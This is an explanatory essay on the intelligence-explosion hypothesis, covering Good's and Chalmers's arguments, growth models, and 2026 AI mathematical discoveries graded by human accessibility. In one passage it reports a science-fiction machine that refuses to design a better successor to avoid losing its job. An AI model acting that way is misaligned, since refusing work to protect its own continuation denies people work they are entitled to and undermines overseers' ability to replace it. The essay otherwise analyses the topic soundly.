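# Machines that discover things no human can do, and whether such discovery could feed on itself

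## The idea and the terms it needs

An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. The argument is that people create AI systems through research and engineering, which are kinds of thinking, so a machine that thinks better than people should also be better at creating AI systems. The systems it creates should then be even better at that work. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists have debated this argument since the 1960s. The question is now also practical, because the companies that build the most advanced AI systems use them in their own research.

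### Good's argument

The British mathematician Irving John Good named the idea an "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. People who quote the line often leave out this condition.

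Alan Turing had come close to the same idea in 1951, when he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) quotes this remark in *AI Risk & Opportunity* and traces a first version of Good's argument to 1959.

Good was responding to B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in August 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because having children is an easier way to produce a human brain. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary abilities would be a poor investment, but guessed that if engineers could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the money. This guess is important because it amounts to a claim that progress has no natural stopping place at the human level, but Good offered no derivation of it. Good also thought that an ultraintelligent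 machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, which was wrong. Good's prediction that it would contain a very large artificial neural network and learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement fits today's leading systems rather well.

The famous passage describes a single step, from one machine to a better one. Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the passage only implies the repetition, in which the first machine creates a second, the second creates a third, and each has to be better at AI research than its predecessor. After the passage was published, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote out the implied steps as premises.

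### The loop in four steps

Good's word "design" covers several stages, and the process can stall at any of them.

1. A system has some ability that bears on building AI, such as writing and testing the code that trains AI models.
2. With that ability it discovers an improvement, for instance a training method that gets the same result from a fifth less computation.
3. Engineers, or the system itself, build the improvement into the next system.
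4. The better system searches again, and may find what the earlier one would have missed.

Researchers have already used AI for part of this loop on a small scale, though people did nearly all the rest of the work. Ord's examples are the use of AI in 2016 to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and in 2022 to design a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices. Matrix multiplication is the arithmetic that neural networks do most, so a faster method can speed up the kind of system that found it.

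Many discoveries do not feed back in this way. A new antibiotic or a theorem about prime numbers could be a major find and still leave the discoverer no more able than before. It also matters whether the system has made one find or acquired a *capability*, meaning a kind of task it can reliably do. One lucky result improves the next system once, while a capability for finding such results can keep producing improvements. The third step takes time, and the length of one full turn, which Ord calls the *generation time*, limits how quickly gains can build on one another. The growth equations describe whether each turn yields more or less than the last.

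### How a discovery gets back to the discoverer

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separate three routes, which differ mainly in how long they take.

The quickest route is through software, meaning better training algorithms, better data, and better ways of using a trained model. Training a new leading model took about three months when they wrote, and improving an already trained model takes much less time. AI companies can automate this route sooner than the others because everything on it happens inside computers and they have detailed records of their own workflows.

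The next route is chip technology, in which AI would do the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year. The slowest of the three routes is chip production, in which robots would mine the materials and build and run the factories. A new factory takes years to build. Both hardware routes improve AI even if the software stays the same, because more computing power lets the same methods produce more capable models and lets more copies run at once.

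Discovery could also feed on itself through science more broadly. A discovery in materials science, for example, can lead to better chips, sometimes after a very long delay. Davidson and colleagues regard this as a minor source of progress compared with chip design itself.

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so this kind of feedback is older than modern AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest that the new loop might differ in how much of the work machines do. Their group of 22 includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists from the leading companies. When a tool does a tenth of a job, doubling its speed barely shortens the whole job. As AI systems replace people in more of the research, each improvement speeds up more of the work that produces the next one.

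The first two routes are already in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) says that AI developers routinely use AI tools to write training code, design hardware architectures and generate artificial training data.

### How developers train and run a model

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed", which is a fair summary of the method. A language model is a neural network, in effect an enormous set of adjustable numbers that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the next word. The numbers start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. A training program feeds in real text, compares each prediction with the word that actually follows, and shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an immense number of times.

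A further stage, a form of reinforcement learning, uses tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. The model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This matters for discovery because a successful attempt need not resemble anything a person has written. The engineers know exactly what procedure they followed, but they cannot fully explain how the resulting network works.

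Running a finished model is called inference, and the model's numbers usually stay fixed while it runs. The model generates text in small pieces called tokens. This text can include intermediate reasoning and, if the model has access to tools, commands to other programs. A model that works through a task by taking actions and reading the results is called an *agent*.

A trained model can also run as many copies at once, so adding computing power can have the same effect as adding staff. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day would equal twenty million researcher-days of work every day, though they say this could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate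 assumes AI researchers that are as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's models, so it describes what existing hardware could support if such systems arrived.

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test ideas about them. Developers have to divide the same machines among these three uses. *Software progress* means gains from better algorithms, data and code on the same hardware. If a new method reaches last year's result with a third of the computation, software has improved threefold. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gains from software progress. In March 2025, Davidson and colleagues used figures that had training compute growing 4.2-fold a year and algorithms improving 3-fold a year. Together these give 12.6-fold annual growth in effective compute, for which they use a round figure of ten.

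The measure is convenient, but some of what it counts as software progress may depend on growth in hardware. Chan and colleagues point out that some software advances bring their full benefit only on very large computers. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is high and fairly small ones when it is low.

### Five notions that come apart

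Each of the following can occur without the one after it: human-level AI, superhuman skill, superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Discussions of the subject often conflate them, as though human-level AI brought the rest with it.

*Human-level AI* can do roughly what a capable person can do across all kinds of thinking. Bowden's pointless machine is a pure example, because it would match an ordinary person at everything without beating the best people at anything.

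A system can also be *superhuman in one field*. Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for about two decades, but they cannot draft a letter. *Superintelligence* means far exceeding the best humans in practically every kind of thinking, which is close to what Good called ultraintelligence.

Even a superintelligence might not redesign itself, for example if its owners strictly forbid it. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He did not think such a refusal would delay improvement for long, since the machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

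*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Ord uses the term in this wide sense, whether people do almost all of the work or none of it, and whether the gains explode or soon taper off. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by the AI company Anthropic, uses it more narrowly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". This difference explains some apparent disagreements over whether recursive self-improvement has begun. In the wide sense it has, but Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not reached the level needed to trigger an explosion.

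An *intelligence explosion* is an extreme AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and Davidson and colleagues decline to set one.

The explosion might come before superintelligence, rather than after it as Good described. The loop needs a system that is good at *AI R&D*, the research and engineering by which people build and improve AI systems, but the system need not also excel at diplomacy or poetry. Pachocki says more generally that AI can be very useful or dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. A system with a narrow but sufficient advantage in AI research might therefore start an explosion that then produces superintelligence.

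### Three kinds of growth

The argument depends on the exact meaning of "exponential", which people often use loosely to mean "very fast". All three quantities in the table start at 1 and reach 2 after a year.

| Year | Linear: adds 1 each year | Exponential: doubles each year | Super-exponential: grows by 100%, then 200%, then 300%, and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
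| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 39,916,800 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so its percentage rate falls. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and gains 1 each year grows by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and 33% in the third. In exponential growth the percentage rate stays the same, and in super-exponential growth it keeps rising.

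So far, exponential growth in effective compute has come with fairly steady progress in what AI can do. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each jump the size of GPT-2 to GPT-3, or GPT-3 to GPT-4 (successive OpenAI models), took about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, such a jump comes every three years. For the jumps to come closer and closer together, effective compute has to grow super-exponentially.

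An explosion could still happen without continuing acceleration. If replacing human researchers immediately made progress ten times faster, and the pace then stayed constant, progress that would have taken three years would take less than four months.

Super-exponential growth can have a finite value on every date, as in the last column of the table. In *singular growth*, the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that super-exponential growth need not be singular, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. When the equations give an infinite value at some date, a factor they leave out must change the growth before then.

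## What it means to discover something no human can do

The argument for an intelligence explosion relies on machines finding abilities and methods that no person has. Machines have made many discoveries that people had not yet made, but there is much less evidence of discoveries that people never could have made. A feedback loop may not need discoveries of that second kind.

### Results and capabilities

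A *result* is a single finished item, such as a proof, a molecule or a winning move, whereas a capability is the ability to do a kind of task reliably. A system can have either without the other. It might prove one famous theorem and then fail on the next hundred, while a pocket calculator is very good at arithmetic but has never produced a publishable result.

Some results are also methods. An algorithm is a single discovery that lets whoever runs it carry out a whole class of tasks. If those tasks are relevant to building AI, the algorithm can help AI make further discoveries. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for such methods by rewriting programs and keeping the versions that score best.

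Even a method in a relevant area may have no practical use. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists the results that matter most to a theoretical computer scientist. One is a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than n log n steps, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The new method takes n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, though the exact number of nines may be slightly different. For numbers with a billion digits, this formula saves less than one part in a trillion.

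A new algorithm for multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic of neural networks, looks more promising. The number of steps it needs to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power 2.25, compared with about 2.373 for the previous approach. These growth rates leave out fixed overheads, which are so large in the earlier algorithms that nobody uses those algorithms on real computers. The new algorithm will help people train models only if it is also faster for matrices of practical size.

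The model's ability to find proofs is better evidence that discovery could feed on itself than any single theorem is. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, so the model made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If every failed attempt took as much as a success, the total would still be only about 32 hours per result. Even this low success rate can amount to a capability in mathematics, because wherever a program can check the proofs, it can discard the failures.

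Luck is an even poorer explanation for the two proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP released on 23 November 2026. The conjecture, which theorists had wanted to prove since the late 1970s, says that certain easily stated formulas need a very large number of additions and multiplications to compute. Anthropic released its proof first. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own, with a slightly weaker bound, later the same day. But proving theorems is only one part of AI R&D, which also involves much engineering and experiment.

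### Four grades of discovery

Discoveries also differ in how far they exceed human ability. The four grades below depend on whether people could have made the discovery, whether they can check it, and whether they can learn to do it themselves.

| Grade | Could people find it? | Can people check it? | Can people learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undone | Yes, in a realistic time | Yes | Yes |
| Checkable | Not in practice | Yes | Not so far |
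| Learnable | Not in practice | Yes, at least by trying it out | Yes, once a machine shows them |
| Inaccessible | No | No | No |

"People" here means the best specialists with their usual tools. A discovery can change grade, for instance when someone rewrites an unreadable proof so that others can follow it. Whether people could have found something is the hardest part to establish, because the question is counterfactual. The best evidence is usually how long they had looked and how close they had come.

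### Go after AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human expert playing that move at about one in ten thousand. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) cites the move as a prominent example of knowledge unique to machines.

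That figure makes the move unlikely for a person, but not impossible. A Go board has only 361 points, and any professional could have considered this one, but they had no reason to think it was good. AlphaGo estimated about the same probability for Lee's decisive move in the fourth game, the only game it lost.

The way professionals played afterwards is more informative than a single move. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman Go program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller gap between the two estimates counted as a better decision.

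According to Scientific American's account of the research, the quality of Go players' decisions stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories of 2016 and 2017. Players also started to introduce new moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to good decisions than familiar ones, but Shin and colleagues found that novelty was associated with better play afterwards.

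This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed. An AI program also sets the standard of quality, so players who simply memorised AI openings would score well. Still, the timing is hard to explain without AI. The average had barely moved in six decades of professional effort, then rose within about five years of players seeing a machine's games. Professionals probably would not have made the same gains soon by themselves, but they could use the new ideas well once they had them, so this knowledge belongs in the learnable grade.

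### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In a more direct test, Schut and colleagues looked for specific chess ideas that AlphaZero used and people lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to people. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's internal activity along the continuation it preferred with the activity along worse ones, and looked for a pattern that was at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. In symbols, they wanted a vector v such that

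v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t,

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are lists of numbers recording the network's activity after t steps of the preferred line and of a worse one. Many vectors can meet this condition. The researchers took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs, because such a vector tends to consist mostly of zeros and so gives a concise pattern. Each pattern is a candidate "concept".

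A teaching test then removed 97.6% of the candidates. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. It trained on some of those positions, and the researchers tested it on others. A novelty test removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, keeping a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did. Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

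Four top grandmasters then tried chess puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried again on new puzzles. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time. In one example position, most players would capture on the h5 square with a rook and keep up the pressure on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

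Four players make a small sample, and practice with the puzzles may account for some of the gain. The design also limits what the experiment can show about what people cannot learn, because the researchers had discarded every concept that a weaker network failed to learn before showing the rest to the grandmasters. The number of discarded candidates does not tell us how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn, since they include familiar ideas and patterns that fit only one position.

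Grandmasters might have found many of these moves with more time, since each was one of a few dozen legal options, but they would have needed a reason to look. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people have assumptions about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero lacks these assumptions because it was trained without human games.

In the teaching test, the student network trained for 50 rounds on a small set of examples and reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play. By that count, finding an idea took 200 to 2,000 times as much training as learning it from a teacher. This bears on whether discovery could feed on itself, because a later system could learn what an earlier one had discovered with far less training.

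### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematicians can often check a proof they could not have found, so mathematics is a natural place to look for discoveries of this kind. Not all of the AI results of 2026 are of this kind, however.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. The problem was hard enough to stay open for 80 years, but the speed of that improvement suggests that mathematicians already had most of the necessary ideas and had not put them together.

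That summer, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open problems using tokens that would have cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Researchers had already tried seriously to solve at least some of these problems and failed. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes spending a couple of years in graduate school on one of them.

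The October release was much larger, and its results vary a good deal in how likely people would have been to find them. Many researchers had been closing in on a proof that a certain type of shallow quantum circuit cannot tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and they would probably have found it in a few more years. By contrast, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked in 2007 whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation at all if it could consult the right source of yes-or-no answers. Most specialists expected the answer to be no, and more time might not have helped those trying to prove it, because the model proved that the answer is yes.

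The best-documented case is the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns long lists of constraints, each of which links two unknowns so that the value of either one fixes the value of the other. In some lists nearly all the constraints can hold at once, and in others hardly any can. The conjecture says, roughly, that telling the two kinds of list apart is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. It implies that even slightly improving on the standard approximations for many optimisation problems is equally hard.

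OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, and the company published a computer-checked version of the proof with the paper. A day later, Aaronson wrote that no human appeared to have understood the proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called a central construction "alien craziness".

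But people had been getting closer. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had worked on related problems for seven years. Minzer and two graduate students had already proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture. On 11 September, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), friends began asking Minzer about rumours of an OpenAI proof, and three days later the team posted its unpolished 95-page manuscript.

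Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural construction, so people might well have eventually proved the conjecture another way. It is much less clear that they would ever have found the model's construction. The theorem may therefore belong in the undone grade even if this proof does not.

The computer check relies on Lean, a language for writing proofs in which every step has to follow explicit rules. A comparatively small program checks each step and rejects any that breaks them, so nobody has to follow the proof itself. But someone still has to read the theorem's formal statement and confirm that it matches what mathematicians meant. Johan Commelin, who directs the organisation behind a large library of Lean proofs, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that this job needs human experts. He added that some of OpenAI's formal versions appeared to prove less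 than the corresponding papers.

Machines can check proofs far longer than anyone could read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean code is 17.4 million lines long, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish it. The length alone does not mean that people cannot understand the ideas, since formal proofs spell out many details that mathematicians normally skip.

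Three days after the October release, about 42% of the papers had formal versions. OpenAI had withdrawn three papers over a misplaced minus sign. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that several papers in the field were too vague for a person to verify. Such papers do not yet belong in any of the grades, because nobody can tell whether they contain a discovery.

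In another case, people evidently learned the machine's discovery before they published it, since they rewrote it themselves. In the minimum spanning tree problem, every link in a network has a weight, and the goal is to connect everything using the links with the lowest total weight. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that solves it without random choices, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. Aaronson reports that they credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

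People had also come close to it. By 1995 they had an algorithm that was just as fast but used random choices. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published one without random choices and proved that, up to a constant factor, no other could be faster, but they could not determine how fast it was. The new result implies that their algorithm also runs in time proportional to the size of the network, so computer scientists had had an algorithm of the kind they were looking for since 2002 but had been unable to prove it.

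Another paper, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), cited the new algorithm before the end of November. Its acknowledgements credit two Astra models with help on some of the proofs and the writing. AI-assisted results can evidently follow one another within days, although neither result was a discovery about AI.

### Are people universal explainers?

None of these discoveries belongs in the inaccessible grade. An example would be hard to recognise, because people who cannot check a discovery have to infer it from its effects, such as a machine's repeated wins. Scoring such an ability without a human baseline is a separate problem. Chess endgames come fairly close to this grade. Computers have worked backwards from checkmate through every position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves. Strong players see no plan in these wins and nobody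 has learned to play them, though anyone can confirm them by repeating the computation.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that nothing is in principle beyond human understanding, and calls people "universal explainers". His argument builds on the fact that a simple general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that a more advanced one can, if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that explanation works in a similar way. People can guess at new explanations, criticise them and replace them on any subject, and they can use writing and computers to make up for the brain's limited memory and speed. A machine that could really think would then be another universal explainer, perhaps a much faster one, and people could in time understand whatever it understood.

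This is a serious objection. Anyone who believes a machine could grasp an explanation that no person could ought to say which step a person with unlimited time and paper would fail to follow. The record so far also fits Deutsch's view quite well, since Go players and chess grandmasters learned from machines once they had something to study.

But unlike the universality of computers, which is a mathematical result, the universality of human explanation is a conjecture. People can carry out a computation by hand without understanding what it does. The objection also depends heavily on people having unlimited time. A language model that uses a hundred billion parameters to produce each token has to do about two hundred billion arithmetic operations. A person doing one operation a second without a break would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token.

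Mathematics gives another reason for caution. With a technique of Kurt Gödel's, one can write a short formal statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If the formal system is consistent, the statement is true, because a short proof of it would produce a contradiction. The system can also prove it by checking every shorter candidate, but no one could read that proof. Deutsch has a good reply, which is that the few sentences above explain why the statement is true, by stepping outside the formal system and assuming that it is consistent. New concepts often shorten an argument enormously, but nobody has shown that they always can.

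Even if Deutsch is right, each new system in the feedback loop benefits from earlier improvements whether or not anyone understands them. People could still be studying the first discovery when the systems make the tenth.

### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, somewhat as people are smarter than chimpanzees. Pachocki writes that he expects to see "machines meaningfully smarter than ourselves", which could mean any of these.

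Deutsch's objection applies only to the quality of thought, so it doesn't rule out machines that think faster than people and in much greater numbers. Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles. This compares components rather than whole minds, and a single cycle accomplishes very little, but it suggests that the brain is far from any physical speed limit.

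Even if machines never surpass people in quality of thought, they could outdo them through speed or numbers. A mind exactly as able as Minzer's but a hundred times faster would get through seven years of work in less than four weeks. Bostrom estimates that a mind running at a million times human speed could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Extra copies don't speed up work in which each step depends on the one before, but a hundred copies can try a hundred approaches at once. OpenAI's October release benefited from this breadth, since the model could attempt thousands of problems and fail at most of them. The twenty million researcher-days of work per day that Chan and colleagues estimated would also not require machines to think better than people.

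Most of the argument for an intelligence explosion therefore holds even if machine thinking is no different in quality from human thinking. Compressing years of AI progress into months requires faster research, and faster, more numerous machines can achieve that to the extent that research consists of thinking. Faster thinking does not by itself speed up experiments or factories. Without a difference in quality, though, the argument no longer supports the claim that machines would make discoveries forever closed to people.

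Even if Deutsch is right that every discovery is accessible to humans in principle, many will be inaccessible in practice if they come fast enough. After the October release, an algebraic topologist complained to Quanta Magazine that mathematicians "simply don't have the resources to correct the record". Given time, specialists might be able to understand all 722 papers, but still be unable to read them all before the next batch arrives.

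Bostrom also argues that the three forms of superintelligence could eventually achieve the same things, because any one of them could develop the technology to create the other two. A large population of fast but ordinary minds could do the research that leads to a quality superintelligence, if such a thing is possible. In the shorter run, Bostrom thinks quantity can be a poor substitute for quality, and doubts that a building full of hack writers could produce a novel as good as Proust's. The same would apply to AI research if the decisive improvements depended on rare insights.

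In chess, better judgment can outweigh speed. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs, while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second, because it was much better at judging which positions were worth examining. It is unclear whether anything similar explains the Unique Games proof. The model may have had better intuition about the problem than any specialist, or it may have tried far more constructions than a person would have the patience to try. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the October results.

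## The argument, premise by premise

The discoveries of 2026 show that machines can find things that people had looked for without success. Good's argument needs something more, which is that each discovery helps with the next. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Machines will surpass humans in every kind of thinking.
2. Discovering better methods and designing machines are kinds of thinking.
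3. So such machines will find improvements to machines that humans could not.
4. Each improvement increases their power to find the next.
5. Nothing stops the process early.
6. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

Step 3 follows logically from the first two, because a machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. But premise 1 assumes that people have left room for improvement. Nobody can surpass a careful player of noughts and crosses, for example, because such a player can always avoid losing. If human engineers were already close to the best possible designs, no machine could do much better, and premise 1 would be false for machine design, the kind of thinking that matters most to the argument.

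Premise 2 is plainly true of working out a design, but less obviously true of the experiments and manufacturing that turn the design into a working machine. Premises 1, 4 and 5 are predictions that only evidence can support.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The gains could shrink so quickly that they add up to very little, or each one could take a decade. Premise 4 therefore needs to specify how large the gains are and how soon they come, and most of the serious disagreement is about those two points.

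### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. "Singularity" is his word for an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. He distinguishes three levels:

- *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
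- *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The argument has three premises: there will be AI before long, AI+ will come soon after AI, and AI++ will come soon after AI+. Each holds "absent defeaters", which roughly means unless something prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the machines are conscious.

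"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. These limits are so long that all three premises could be true even if AI never makes years of progress in months. Chalmers expects the later steps to be faster, because AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain. He also describes a "speed explosion", an idea from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose processor designers double computing speed with every two years of work, and they run on the processors they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one and the next takes six months, so infinitely many would fit into four years. The laws of physics rule out infinitely many doublings but may allow a long run of them.

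Chalmers gives two arguments for human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Intelligence may have evolved on only a tiny fraction of planets, and on the others there would be nobody to notice the failure. In a second article called *The Singularity*, published in 2012, Chalmers responded to 26 commentaries and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Machine learning, which he had listed as one possible route to AI, has since provided better evidence for this premise than either argument.

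The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them. Brain simulation may not be either, because making a simulation more accurate only brings it closer to the original brain. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. An opponent could reply that human intelligence is at or near a maximum. It may be, but chess and Go programs have overtaken the best human players, so human ability is not the maximum in those games.

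The step from AI+ to AI++ is where the feedback comes in. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system and AI₀ its creator, which may be human, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. Chalmers then reasons as follows:

- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
- Whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
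- If the series never ends, it eventually reaches AI++.

The first line is true by definition. The argument then proceeds by mathematical induction from AI₁ to AI₂, from AI₂ to AI₃, and so on without limit. The second line depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

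The proportionality thesis fails if the gains diminish. In one of Chalmers's examples, a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Such a series can continue forever without rising more than about 21% above its starting point. When the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that shrinking steps can converge on a limit, Chalmers answered that every step in the argument is at least δ by definition. This is correct, but the second line of the argument is still false if a system can no longer create a successor that is better by δ. Chalmers agreed that the whole argument may depend on the proportionality thesis, and was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on it.

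Chalmers reports a good test of the thesis, proposed by a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. Suppose people train a superteacher, who teaches better than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yet nobody expects one. A teacher who is 10% better than another doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the capacity of the brain limits how good any pupil can become. Good's argument has the same form, so it can only be stronger because of some fact about machines. For example, engineers can give a machine more computing power, but a teacher can't enlarge a pupil's brain.

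### An ability that produces more of itself

Many people doubt that there is a single quantity called intelligence, or that humans and machines could both be scored on it. Chalmers has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on such a quantity. It needs only a *self-amplifying capacity*, G, and some other ability that people care about, H. For example, G might be programming skill and H some kind of scientific reasoning.

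Let G(x) be how much of the capacity a system x has, and let G′(x) be the most that x could give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from people, if it meets two conditions:

- People can create a system with more G than they have, so G′(people) > G(people).
- From people onwards, multiplying G by some factor multiplies G′ by at least the same factor.

If human programming skill is set at 100 and the best programming system people can build scores 110, that system is 1.1 times as good as its creators. It can therefore build a system at least 1.1 times as good as the best they could build, which gives 121. That second system can build a third that scores 133. At this rate, the series passes 100 times the human level in 49 generations, so the conditions need to hold only that long to reach it.

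H can follow G much more loosely. For any level of H, there only has to be some level of G high enough to come with it. The systems in the series may not need H themselves, as long as they can create other systems that have it. Chalmers's example is happiness, since a brilliant designer might be miserable and still know how to create happy systems.

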